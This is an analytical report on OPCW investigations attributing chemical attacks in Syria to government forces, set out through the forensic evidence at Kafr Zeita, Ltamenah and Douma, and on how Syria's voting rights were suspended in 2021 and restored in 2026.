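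Custody is much tighter once an object reaches the OPCW. Its laboratory in the Netherlands divides each sample and sends sealed portions to two outside laboratories, along with control samples to test their accuracy. But these precautions cannot correct a mistake or fraud that occurred in the months before the object arrived. The FFM recognised this problem in its report on Ltamenah, noting that complete, direct and immediate access to a site gives investigators their best chance of collecting good evidence (OPCW, 2017).

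### What counts as reasonable grounds

The IIT names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person or group was involved, meaning enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe it. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses the same phrase as its test for issuing an arrest warrant, but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. An IIT finding therefore formally meets about the same standard as an arrest warrant, though the evidence in a particular case may be much stronger.

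The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the JIM graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and described the evidence on Khan Shaykhun as sufficient. The IIT has only one grade, so readers have to work through a report to find out whether a finding met the standard easily or only just.

The team takes "perpetrator" to mean anyone directly or indirectly involved in an attack, including pilots, organisers and sponsors. Rebels who released chlorine to frame the government would also count, because the Convention bans any use of a chemical weapon, whatever the motive.

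### The cylinder at Kafr Zeita

The fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) issued in January, concerns Kafr Zeita, a town about 30 km north of Hama. Rebel groups had launched an offensive towards Hama in late August 2016 and came within 13 km of its airbase. On the evening of 1 October, witnesses in a valley outside the town heard a helicopter and then an impact, without the loud explosion of an ordinary bomb. Some noticed a smell like chlorine-based cleaning products. The IIT identified 62 people with symptoms, at least 35 of whom received hospital treatment. Nobody died. The next morning people photographed a ruptured yellow gas cylinder at the bottom of the valley, beside caves that the rebels were using and about 300 metres from an underground hospital.

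The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and it had data from 13 samples. It considered four explanations:

- An aircraft had dropped the cylinder.
- Someone had fired it, or delivered it in some other way, from the ground.
- Someone had planted a cylinder from an earlier attack and released a chemical in the valley, so that the victims' symptoms were real.
- Someone had planted an empty commercial cylinder, and the victims were acting.

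The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017. A munitions specialist compared it with photographs from the morning after the attack and concluded that it was the cylinder they showed. In October 2024 the team took 12 new samples of its rust, paint and brass.

The markings stamped into the cylinder include "CL2", for chlorine gas, and the year of manufacture, 2001. "CL2" indicates what the manufacturer expected the cylinder to hold, but somebody could have refilled it with another gas. In a March 2026 correction, the OPCW (2026) said that it had listed the markings only to describe the cylinder, not to indicate its origin or what it contained in this incident. Investigators therefore have to rely on chemical evidence to show that chlorine was used.

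The first clue was chloride in the cylinder's rust. Chlorine turns into chloride when it reacts, and rust in a rural area away from the sea normally contains almost no chloride. Rust from inside the cylinder contained 2.9 milligrams per gram, which is consistent with the storage of chlorine gas. On the outside, two samples from the neck contained 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams per gram, while two from the body contained only 0.2 and 0.3, as expected if chlorine had streamed out of the broken top. A sample from the base contained 0.6 milligrams per gram, which does not fit a steady decline from top to bottom. The team attributes this to the cylinder rolling down the slope after it hit the ground, so that the gas spread unevenly along it.

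The yellow paint on the cylinder contained fatty acids that react with chlorine. The IIT commissioned research to find a product of this reaction that could serve as a marker, and laboratories then found 21 times as much of it near the cylinder's neck as on its body. The paint had clearly been exposed to some reactive form of chlorine, but bleach would have left the same marker.

Investigators used the brass valve to tell the two apart. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas draws the zinc out of its surface, leaving a red-brown layer of copper. Copper made up 62% of the metal inside the broken valve but 94% to 96% of its corroded surface. When a forensic laboratory exposed fresh brass to three chemicals, chlorine gas turned it red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid caused only limited browning after 24 hours. Photographs from the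 morning after the attack show a red-brown valve.

### Whether somebody staged the attack

The chemical evidence shows that chlorine gas came out of the top of the cylinder, but not how the cylinder got to the valley. The Assad government had long said that rebels staged such attacks so they could blame the government, and the team tested that explanation in several ways.

The colour of the brass valve helped the team rule out a cylinder left over from an earlier attack. The red-brown surface does not last, because paler corrosion grows over it. At Saraqib in 2018, the valve of a similar cylinder was red-brown less than 12 hours after the attack and had visibly changed 14 days later. Anyone who planted a used cylinder at Kafr Zeita would have needed one that had released its gas very recently, and the team knew of no other reported attack in the area recent enough to have supplied one. The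 argument is reasonable, although the comparison relies on photographs of only one other cylinder.

If rebels had staged the attack with an empty commercial cylinder, they would have had to fake the chemical traces in the rust, paint and brass. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) thought that only highly skilled chemists, using several chemicals, could have done this. But rebels could have produced the same traces much more simply by bringing a full cylinder of chlorine and breaking it open at the site. The chemical evidence cannot exclude this, so the case against staging depends heavily on the damage to the metal.

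The cylinder's head had bulged, but the rest had not. This happens when a cylinder full of liquefied gas lands nose first, because the pressure of the liquid is highest at that end. A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky ground and found that the damage required a speed of about 120 metres per second (432 km/h), nearly perpendicular to the slope. The sides of the valley are at most 30 metres high. If we ignore air resistance, a fall from that height gives a speed of only 24 metres per second, and the cylinder would have to fall more than 730 metres to reach 120. The FFM had found no traces of explosives on it, and the expert thought that faking the bulge by other means would have been extremely complex.

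The team also ruled out that the cylinder had been fired from the ground. It had no sign of a rocket motor, and a gun would have needed a barrel at least five times as wide as those of modern field artillery to fire it.

Pieces of a metal cradle with a stabilising fin lay near the point of impact. No one had documented this design in an earlier attack, and it later became standard for the Syrian government's chlorine bombs. Rebels trying to frame the government would more likely have copied a weapon it had already used.

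The witnesses' accounts mostly agree with the physical evidence. However, at least 14 people described a yellow cloud lit by the setting sun, although the sun set at 18:16 and the team puts the attack between 19:00 and 19:40. Such mistakes are common when people recall an event years later, and they are a good reason to give the cylinder more weight than the witnesses' memories.

### From the valley to Hama airbase

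A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations to find out which aircraft could have dropped the cylinder. A slow helicopter could have done it from above 800 metres, and a fast one from above 550. A plane could have done it only by flying unusually slowly, at no more than 150 metres, and in a direction that no witness described. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The cradle's straps were too weak to hold the cylinder reliably under an aircraft, so the team concluded that the crew had pushed it out of the cargo bay. That conclusion, together with the cylinder's size and weight, pointed to an Mi-8 or the closely related Mi-17.

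Thirteen airbases were within range. Rebels held six of them and had no aircraft. The team excluded Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the front line to be used for this kind of mission so far away. Satellite images showed no helicopters of the right type at two others. That left Khmeimim, Shayrat, T4 and Hama.

The team had less evidence for choosing between these four. Hama was the nearest, 34 km from Kafr Zeita, and satellite images showed the right type of helicopter there in the weeks before and the days after the attack. At least five spotters, who watched for aircraft and warned people in rebel areas, also pointed to Hama. But the airbase's flight records for that day contain no matching flight. Experts told the team that Syria might have kept chemical missions out of its records, which is plausible but hard to test. The team also had recordings said to be of the pilot talking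 to flight control, but couldn't establish whether they were genuine.

Russia flew the same types of helicopter in Syria and was fighting alongside government forces north of Hama, but the IIT found nothing to suggest that Russia had operated this one. That is weaker than proof that a Syrian crew was on board, though the evidence as a whole suggests one was.

The helicopters at Hama formally belonged to a regular air force squadron, but the air force had put several of them under the control of the Tiger Forces. The team based this finding on documents and at least one witness statement, and it had found the same arrangement at Saraqib and Douma. In the fifth report, the OPCW also listed the chlorine attack at Ltamenah among those by Tiger Forces helicopters. But in 2020 the team had found too little corroboration to conclude this, so the pattern is somewhat less solid than the fifth report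 suggests.

The Syrian government supplied the flight records. Assad fled the country in December 2024, and two months later the new president promised OPCW investigators full access. In September 2025 Syrian officials gave the IIT information and documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of its investigations. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) acknowledged the officials' help in *Syria* (2026). Security and logistical problems still kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita before it finished its investigation, though its experts thought a visit would have added little after so many years.

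### How chemistry linked the Ltamenah sarin to Syria

Chlorine is so common that the team could not trace the gas used at Ltamenah to a source by chemical analysis. Sarin, a nerve agent, is easier to trace because its ingredients and the way its makers produce them leave impurities and by-products that together form a kind of chemical signature.

Syria's sarin was binary, which means that its makers kept the main ingredients apart until shortly before use. The Syrian M4000 bomb held them in separate compartments, and they were mixed before the bomb went onto an aircraft.

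Two laboratories found sarin on a bomb fragment and in a sample from the crater left by the attack on 24 March 2017. Other samples, taken up to 100 metres away, contained related chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reported that one key component linked this sarin to the Syrian government's. The wider mixture also matched what chemists would expect from DF made with Syria's methods and raw materials. Samples from the Khan Shaykhun attack, which the JIM had already blamed on Syria, were very similar. The IIT, as quoted in The Trench, added that it knew of no other state or group that had made this type of sarin.

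The full analysis is in a classified annex. Every member state can read it, including Russia and Syria, but independent chemists cannot, so the public has to take much of the detail on trust.

Even a perfect match would show only who made the sarin, and rebels might have captured some. The team therefore needed separate evidence of who used it. The bomb fragment was part of a nose cone, and its shape and thickness fitted the M4000 but not Syria's other model of chemical bomb. Syria had told the OPCW that it converted 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and used them before joining the Convention, a claim inspectors had never been able to verify. Flight data showed a Syrian Su-22 leaving Shayrat airbase shortly before the attack, and only Syria's air force flew that type in the area. The team accepted that rebels could have made a similar crater with the right amount of explosive,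 but to stage the whole attack they would also have needed Syrian-type sarin, a piece of a Syrian chemical bomb and a Syrian plane overhead at the right moment.

### What the team leaves to others

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) leaves findings of criminal guilt to the courts and final findings of non-compliance to the OPCW's political organs. Those organs later based a penalty on the IIT's Ltamenah report. The IIT also passes evidence to a United Nations body that prepares files for prosecutors. The public versions of its reports omit the names of commanders, which the OPCW keeps in a confidential annex that member states can consult.

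The team is equally careful about who gave the orders. It concluded that attacks like the three at Ltamenah happen only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but it could not establish the chain of command for those three. For the Kafr Zeita attack, it had information that the high command had delegated authority to use chlorine to field commanders, but it did not say who ordered the attack.

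### The dispute over Douma

The fiercest argument about the OPCW's work in Syria came from two of its own inspectors. It concerned an attack on Douma, then a rebel-held town, on 7 April 2018. An advance team from the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) set out on 12 April, according to a redacted interim report published by the investigative website Bellingcat (2020). Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW team visits Douma, Syria* (2018) reported that the mission did not collect samples at one of the sites until 21 April, two weeks after the attack. By then the Syrian government and its Russian allies controlled the town.

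The FFM published interim findings that July. It had found possible signs of chlorine and no sign of sarin, but the laboratories had tested only 29 of its 129 samples, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018). It had also visited two places where the Syrian authorities suspected rebels of making chemical weapons, and found no indication of this. In its final report in March 2019, the FFM concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

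Two months later an internal paper by Ian Henderson, an engineer and experienced OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma, leaked. Henderson argued that the state of the two cylinders and of the holes in the buildings did not fit a fall from an aircraft. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks then published a June 2018 email in which a second inspector, later identified as Brendan Whelan, complained that an edited draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. He wrote that the laboratories had found only very small amounts of chlorinated chemicals, and that the draft left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine poisoning. If the two men were right, rebels might have staged the attack that led to the Western air strikes of April 2018.

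Director-General Arias stood by the FFM's conclusions. The OPCW at first replied that Henderson's paper dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and that he could submit it to the new IIT. In February 2020 Arias presented the results of an inquiry into the leaks. He said Henderson had supported the FFM but had not been a member, and had written his paper without authorisation and without seeing all the evidence. Whelan had left the organisation in 2018, before the FFM did most of its analysis. Outside specialists had also studied the cylinders for the FFM and found the damage consistent with a fall.

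The last point answers Henderson's argument directly. The others mostly concern the two men's roles, and a person with a minor role can still be right. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, was among those who called for the dissenting inspectors to have a proper hearing.

In its January 2023 report on Douma, the IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine onto two residential buildings (OPCW, 2023; Arab News, *Syrian regime guilty of chemical attack on Douma, weapons watchdog concludes*). The attack killed 43 civilians, according to UN News (*‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*). In the IIT's account, one of the cylinders ruptured and quickly filled a building with highly concentrated gas, which would help to explain why people died so fast. The team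 also investigated the theory that the attack was staged, but found no concrete information to support it.

The later work on Kafr Zeita gives this finding some indirect support. The cylinders in both places had similar metal cradles and no safety caps over their valves, and the OPCW had received the Kafr Zeita cylinder a year before the attack on Douma. The design was new at the time of the Kafr Zeita attack, which counted against staging there, but rebels could have copied it by 2018, so the same argument doesn't apply to Douma.

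The dissenters had good reason to want caution in the interim report, which came out before the laboratories had tested a quarter of the samples. But their doubts do not provide an equally good explanation of the attack. Anyone who thinks rebels placed the cylinders by hand also has to explain how 43 people died, and nobody has produced solid evidence of who moved the cylinders or when.

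## How Syria lost its voting rights in 2021 and regained them in 2026

The IIT's report on Ltamenah, issued on 8 April 2020, led to the first penalty that OPCW members imposed under Article XII. Syria had joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a large sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020), the organisation's staff had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. The declared chemicals that Syria shipped abroad in 2014 had also been destroyed. But the staff doubted that the declaration was complete, and the Secretariat's Declaration Assessment Team had been questioning Syrian officials about the gaps since 2014. The IIT's finding made these doubts much harder to dismiss, because if Syrian planes dropped sarin in 2017, Syria must have hidden some of its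 stock or made more.

### The Council's 90-day request

In July 2020 France put a draft decision to the Council on behalf of 40 delegations. The Council adopted it on 9 July with 29 votes in favour, one more than it needed. China, Iran and Russia voted against, and nine members abstained, including India, Pakistan and South Africa. *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Masterson, 2020) called the decision the OPCW's most formal finding since 1997 that a state had violated the Convention.

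The Council asked Syria to do three things within 90 days:

- Declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah.
- Declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, sarin precursors and any chlorine not meant for a permitted purpose, as well as its production facilities.
- Resolve all the open questions about its original declaration.

The Council took both of its steps under Article XII, the request and the recommendation of a penalty, in one vote. It told the Director-General to report within 100 days and decided that if he found any of the measures incomplete, it would recommend that the Conference act at its next session.

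This shortcut may have kept the procedure from failing in the Council. Mexico and Cameroon voted for the Council's decision but abstained nine months later, when the Conference voted on the penalty. If both had also abstained in the Council, the draft would have failed with 27 votes. A separate Council vote on the recommendation would have given them a chance to abstain.

Director-General Arias wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July to explain what Syria had to do and offer help. He had received no reply by 14 October, when he reported in the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) that Syria had met none of the three requirements.

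Syria kept some contact with the OPCW. Its ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, spoke to the Conference in November 2020, and his speech was circulated the following year as *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Sabbagh* (Sabbagh, 2021). He said that Syria had answered the Declaration Assessment Team's questions in August and that the latest round of talks had closed several issues. He rejected the first two requirements as "unenforceable and inapplicable", saying that Syria had never used chemical weapons and had none left. He said Syria was willing to keep working on the third, but that 90 days might be unrealistic during a pandemic.

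He had a point about the third requirement, since the two sides had already spent six years on those questions. The deadline was much more reasonable for the first two, because a government should know where its chemical weapons are. But Assad's government had denied every attack, so it could meet them only by confessing. Declaring the facilities behind the Ltamenah bombs would have shown that it had been lying for years. The Trench described Syria's choice in much the same way and concluded that Syria had chosen to keep lying.

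### The Conference vote

France circulated a draft decision for the Conference on 25 November 2020, this time with the support of 46 delegations. Because of the pandemic, the Conference had split its annual session in two and dealt with the budget first, so it did not vote on Syria until April 2021. Eight days before the second part opened, the IIT issued its report on the chlorine attack at Saraqib. Quinn and Masterson (2021) report in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that talks on a text everyone could accept failed.

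On 21 April the Conference adopted the decision by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists every state's vote, including Syria's vote against its own suspension. Abstentions didn't count, so the decision needed 68 of 102 votes and received 19 more than that.

Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* reports the Syrian foreign ministry's objection that only 45% of the members had voted in favour. Like Russia's similar complaint in 2018, this was correct but made no legal difference. The rule on abstentions was again decisive. If abstentions had counted towards the total, the decision would have needed 91 votes and fallen four short.

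Fewer states voted no in 2021 than in the 2018 vote on attribution. The Trench compared the two votes and found that Botswana and the Philippines had switched from no to yes, while eight other states that had voted no in 2018, including India and South Africa, abstained in 2021. No state switched from yes to no, although six switched from yes to abstaining.

Yes votes outnumbered no votes in all five regional groups, and The Trench cited this to counter the Syrian and Russian claim of a Western plot. But only 11 of the 52 African members voted yes and 16 abstained, while 28 of the 29 members in the group of Western European and other states voted yes. The Trench also warned that states in the Global South may become reluctant to take sides if they see these votes as a contest between East and West.

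### The arguments for and against

In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Luis Vassy*, France's ambassador accused Syria of three violations: using chemical weapons, leaving some of its programme out of its declaration, and refusing to cooperate with the Secretariat by denying the IIT visas and information (Vassy, 2021). He said the Council had offered Syria a chance to put things right, and he called the penalty "extremely balanced" because Syria could still speak at the OPCW.

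In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Joseph Manso*, the US ambassador (Manso, 2021) responded to Syria's complaint that the OPCW was treating it unfairly. He pointed out that Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, five chemical warfare agents and several thousand munitions. After seven years and 24 rounds of talks, 19 discrepancies were still unresolved.

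Manso also said that the US estimated Syria had used chemical weapons at least 50 times since joining the Convention, but the sponsors based the penalty on only the three attacks at Ltamenah. This was sensible, because members could read the IIT's evidence on those attacks but would have had to take the US estimate on trust.

Syria's best argument was that it was being treated unequally. Sabbagh complained that nobody had penalised the United States, which was still destroying its own chemical weapons long after the deadline of April 2012. The Conference's report confirms that the United States missed that deadline, as did Libya and Russia, Syria's main defender. Members tolerated these breaches, requiring only regular reports and yearly reviews. But destroying declared weapons late, under inspection, is a much smaller offence than hiding weapons and dropping them on a hospital.

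The Russian Federation (2022) called the decision "a black day" for the OPCW and accused certain states of posing as judges. Quinn and Masterson reported that Russia's UN ambassador, Nebenzia, said the Western countries' real aim was regime change. Governments did decide the case, and some of them had bombed Syria three years earlier. No court reviewed the IIT's findings before the vote. But the Convention gives this decision to governments, and Syria accepted that when it joined.

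Sabbagh also warned that the decision would give Western states a pretext for new attacks on Syria. But three Western governments had carried out air strikes in April 2018 before OPCW inspectors reached any conclusion about Douma, so they had not needed an OPCW finding to act.

### What Syria lost and what it kept

According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body or their subsidiary organs.

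Syria remained a member and kept every other right, including the rights to attend meetings, speak, circulate documents and request a challenge inspection. The Conference stated that the suspension did not affect Syria's duties. Eleven weeks after the suspension, Alrifaiy (2021), in *Statement by Ms Rania Alrifaiy*, told the Council that Syria had met all its obligations to dispose of its weapons.

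The loss was small in practice. Syria had no seat on the Council at the time, so it lost only its one vote among 193 in the Conference and the chance to run for posts. Its vote had not been changing outcomes. In December 2020, for example, Syria was one of 14 states that voted against the OPCW's budget, which passed with 103 votes. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the suspension "largely symbolic", but also a political signal to Syria that members would not accept breaches of the Convention.

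The penalty came four years and four weeks after the first attack at Ltamenah. Just over three years passed before the IIT named the Syrian air force, and the Article XII procedure then took another year. Without the pandemic, that procedure might have taken less than eight months. Members who want faster penalties would therefore gain most from faster investigations.

### No change under Assad

By November 2023, two years and seven months after the suspension, the Syrian government had completed none of the three measures, and the Conference also recommended limits on exports to Syria. Assad's government had still completed none of them when it fell in December 2024. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council described the Assad government's record as "more than 11 years of obstruction".

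There is also no evidence that the suspension prevented attacks. The latest attack that the IIT has attributed to Syrian forces, at Douma, took place three years before the Conference voted. The suspension may have been meant partly to deter other governments from using chemical weapons, but it is very hard to tell whether it has.

### What inspectors found after Assad

The new government inherited Assad's obligations, because a change of government does not release a state from its treaties. It also inherited the suspension and whatever remained of his weapons. Arias told the Council in July 2025 that the Secretariat would help Syria in "a friendly and positive" way but could not ignore the country's status in the organisation (OPCW, 2025).

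Secretariat teams began visiting Syrian sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. By late April 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), at least four of the locations visited might be sites Syria should have declared. Syrian officials had also handed over 37 boxes of documents, containing more than 50,000 pages for staff to register and analyse.

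In January 2026 an OPCW team visited the Aleppo area, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the Secretariat. The Syrian army opened an investigation. In March the OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria because of threats to their security, and they had not returned by late April.

The largest disclosures came shortly before the vote on restoring Syria's rights. Newsday reported that in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets from the Assad years had been found at previously undeclared sites. Abdulghany wrote in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an opinion piece on the Syrian Network for Human Rights website, that Syria amended its declaration on 15 June to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. He noted that this confirmed what the Secretariat had said for years, that Assad's declaration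 was inaccurate and incomplete.

### How the condition for restoring the rights changed

In 2021 the Conference said it would restore Syria's voting rights only once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures. Members later relaxed this condition in stages.

| Decision | Who would restore the rights | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conference, 21 April 2021 | The Conference | Completion of all three measures |
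| Council, 8 October 2025 | The Conference, which the Council encouraged to look at the matter again | "Continued and sustained progress" in eliminating remaining weapons |
| Conference, 28 November 2025 | The Council | A judgement "taking into account any progress made" |
| Council, 9 July 2026 | The Council, which restored them that day | Syria's cooperation, access to sites, documents and amended declaration |

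Syria had not met the original condition. In April 2026 Arias reported that it had still not completed any of the measures. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration remained open on 29 June, ten days before the Council's decision. Manso had also counted 19 open questions in April 2021, though not necessarily the same ones.

Members had good reasons to drop the old condition. The Conference had written it for a government that knew what it was hiding. The new authorities had incomplete records and few experts, and air strikes had hit some of the suspected sites. Under the old condition, an honest search could have worked against them, because each newly discovered site would have raised new questions and delayed completion. Under a test based on progress, a government gets credit for reporting what it finds.

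The change also fits the Convention reasonably well. Article XII allows a suspension to last until a state "undertakes the necessary action" to meet its obligations. In 2021 the Conference read this as requiring the state to complete that action, but it could also be read as requiring the state to be working on it in earnest. Syria would have met that second standard in 2026.

A stricter member could object that "any progress" sets no minimum. The November 2025 decision did not say how many sites Syria had to open or how many questions it had to settle, so the Council had to judge whether Syria had done enough.

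Handing the decision to the Council also meant it could be made sooner, since the next regular Conference was not due until late 2026. Qatar, which had acted for Syria in The Hague during 2025, drafted the decision, and 66 other states co-sponsored it (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). The Council adopted it by consensus on 9 July 2026, six years after the 90-day request, so the Council's stricter voting rule did not matter. The suspension had lasted five years and 11 weeks, including 19 months under the new government.

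Syria's foreign ministry said the decision showed the world's confidence in the country's transformation, as quoted in Al-Monitor's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026).

Members did not want other states to rely on the Syrian case. The Conference stated in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that its decision responded to Syria's specific circumstances and "does not create any precedent for the future". The Council had included the same clause in its October decision.

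The clause means that another suspended state could not claim a right to the same treatment. But members could still choose to treat another state the same way, and a government could still cite Syria's case in asking them to. The Conference can replace its own decisions, so members were always able to drop the strict condition they set in 2021.

### Suspension as pressure and as a reward

Suspension was probably never going to make Assad's government comply. To regain one vote and the right to seek office, it would have had to admit to using sarin, give up whatever weapons it had left and hand over evidence that prosecutors could use against its own officers. Few governments would accept that exchange. A heavier penalty might have changed its decision, but the Convention does not give the OPCW one that it can impose by itself.

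The new government had much less to lose from disclosure than Assad's had, because it could blame everything on him. The Council also noted that Syria now had its own interest in bringing the perpetrators to account. Restoring the rights was an easy gesture for the other members, who had to give up neither money nor their power to inspect. In that sense the suspension was more useful after Assad had gone, because it left members with something to offer his successors.

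It's less clear how much the offer to restore Syria's voting rights influenced its new government. The new president had promised to cooperate eight months before the Council raised the possibility of restoring them. His government also had more to gain elsewhere. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, the day before the Council's decision, the US administration sent Congress its decision on removing Syria from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The offer may have encouraged Syria to amend its declaration in June 2026, but it was hardly the main reason Syria cooperated.

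Members arguably gave up this leverage too early, with 19 questions open and 75 cylinders missing, but they kept other ways to influence Syria. On the day they restored its rights, Council members also approved a plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and arrangements for inspecting storage sites there and at Homs. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, the Council said it would continue to monitor Syria's progress. Syria also needs foreign money and equipment to find and destroy what is left. Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate of €12.3 million in additional needs for 2027 alone.

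The Conference had delegated to the Council only the power to restore Syria's voting rights, not to suspend them. If Syria stopped cooperating, members would have to repeat the whole Article XII procedure to suspend those rights again.

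## Export limits, the Security Council and force: other costs imposed on Syria

Assad's government still did not declare its hidden weapons after Syria lost its OPCW vote in 2021. In November 2023 the Conference turned to the measures in Article XII that it had not yet tried, recommending limits on exports to Syria and referring the case to the United Nations. By then Syria had faced much harsher penalties outside the OPCW, including national sanctions and two rounds of missile strikes.

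### The 2023 limits on exports

The OPCW (2023) described the decision of 30 November 2023 as the first use of Article XII(3), which allows the Conference to recommend collective measures. In the text, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use and the Threat of Future Use* (2023), the Conference found that Syria had caused "serious damage to the object and purpose of the Convention" by using chemical weapons and hiding part of its programme. It recommended that members do three things:

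- Stop the supply to Syria of listed chemical precursors, manufacturing equipment and related technology. This covers goods that start in a member's territory or pass through it, and goods that its nationals, ships or aircraft carry.
- Take any other measures they consider necessary on the chemicals in the Convention's schedules and on possible means of delivery.
- Give as much help as possible to criminal investigations of the attacks in Syria.

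The Conference took the list of goods from the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea (Jakob, *Allegations of and reactions to chemical weapon use*, in SIPRI's yearbook). Unlike those sanctions, the OPCW limits were only a recommendation, to be carried out "in accordance with national laws", so it was left to each government to stop its own companies under its own export rules.

The limits added to the existing rules. The Convention already forbade members to help anyone make chemical weapons, and it restricts trade in scheduled chemicals. But the trade rules are strictest for countries outside the treaty, and Syria was still a member. A company could legally sell Syria factory equipment for an ordinary civilian purpose unless its own government objected. The United States had banned most exports to Syria since 2004, and the European Union had restricted sales of certain chemicals since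 2012. The decision gave governments without such sanctions a ready-made list and a reason to refuse a sale.

It was much less useful against chlorine, which is not in the schedules. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, found that chlorine munitions accounted for at least 89% of the chemical attacks in the war.

The decision passed by 69 votes to 10, with 45 abstentions. It needed 53 of the 79 votes cast for or against. It received 18 fewer votes in favour than the suspension in 2021, and only 36% of members voted for it.

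Jakob records the reasons some states gave. Bolivia abstained because it wanted a decision by consensus. Malaysia abstained because Syria had just resumed talks with the Declaration Assessment Team after a break of two and a half years. China, Iran and Pakistan objected to the IIT, whose findings the draft relied on. Pakistan and Palestine also complained that the sponsors had given delegations too little time to study the draft. The talks Malaysia cited settled none of the 20 questions still open, which weakens its argument for patience. Syria could not vote. Its foreign ministry said the result reflected "Western hatred towards developing countries", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria*.

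It is hard to tell how many governments changed anything, because the Conference did not require members to report what they had done. It told the Director-General to report every year on the Secretariat's work under the decision and on any transfers of scheduled chemicals to Syria that he knew about. The limits also had little time to work, because Assad fell just over a year after the decision.

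One part of the decision applies to member states other than Syria. If the OPCW identifies one of them as a user of chemical weapons, the Director-General must also tell the Council what he knows about transfers of scheduled chemicals to that state. This consequence is very mild, but it requires no further vote.

The recommendation on exports remained in place after the government it was aimed at fell. The OPCW decision of November 2025 that opened the way to restoring Syria's voting rights does not mention the export limits, so withdrawing them would take a separate decision by the Conference.

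### What the Security Council could have done

In the same decision, the Conference judged the case grave enough to refer under Article XII(4). The Director-General had to send a copy of the decision to the UN Secretary-General, for the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Conference urged both bodies to take "appropriate actions". Jakob points out that the Conference had then used every measure in Article XII.

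The referral gave the Security Council little new information. Ten years earlier, in Resolution 2118, the Council had required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and had said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria did not comply. Chapter VII lets the Council order sanctions or authorise force. Stanley-Ryan (2018) explains in *Achieving Chemical Weapons Convention Compliance in the Aftermath of Khan Shaykhun* that this threat was weaker than it looked because Resolution 2118 set no penalty in advance. To impose one, the Council would have to pass another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

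Western governments tried to get the Security Council to impose sanctions on Syria in February 2017, after the JIM had blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks. Their draft resolution would have frozen the assets of Syrian military and government officers, banned them from travelling and banned all helicopter sales to the Syrian government, according to DW's *Russia vetoes UN sanctions on Syria* (2017). The draft named 21 people, organisations and companies, according to AP's *Russia and China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*. It would also have set up a committee and a panel of experts to run the sanctions.

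Nine members voted for the draft on 28 February, the minimum needed to adopt a resolution. Russia and China vetoed it, Bolivia also voted against it, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained, according to UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons* (2017).

Russia's deputy ambassador called the draft a "provocation" and argued that sanctions would undermine peace talks, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. China's ambassador thought it was too early for sanctions because investigations were continuing. The JIM's work as a whole was continuing, but it had already reached its conclusions on the three attacks.

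The proposed helicopter ban was well targeted, because Syrian crews dropped most of their chlorine bombs from Mi-8 and Mi-17 transport helicopters. Analysts cited by Schneider and Lütkefend thought that only 10 to 15 of the air force's nominal 51 still worked in July 2018. But these are Russian models, so a ban would have depended heavily on Russia's cooperation. Five weeks after the veto, a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun. The Security Council never imposed sanctions on Assad's government for using chemical weapons.

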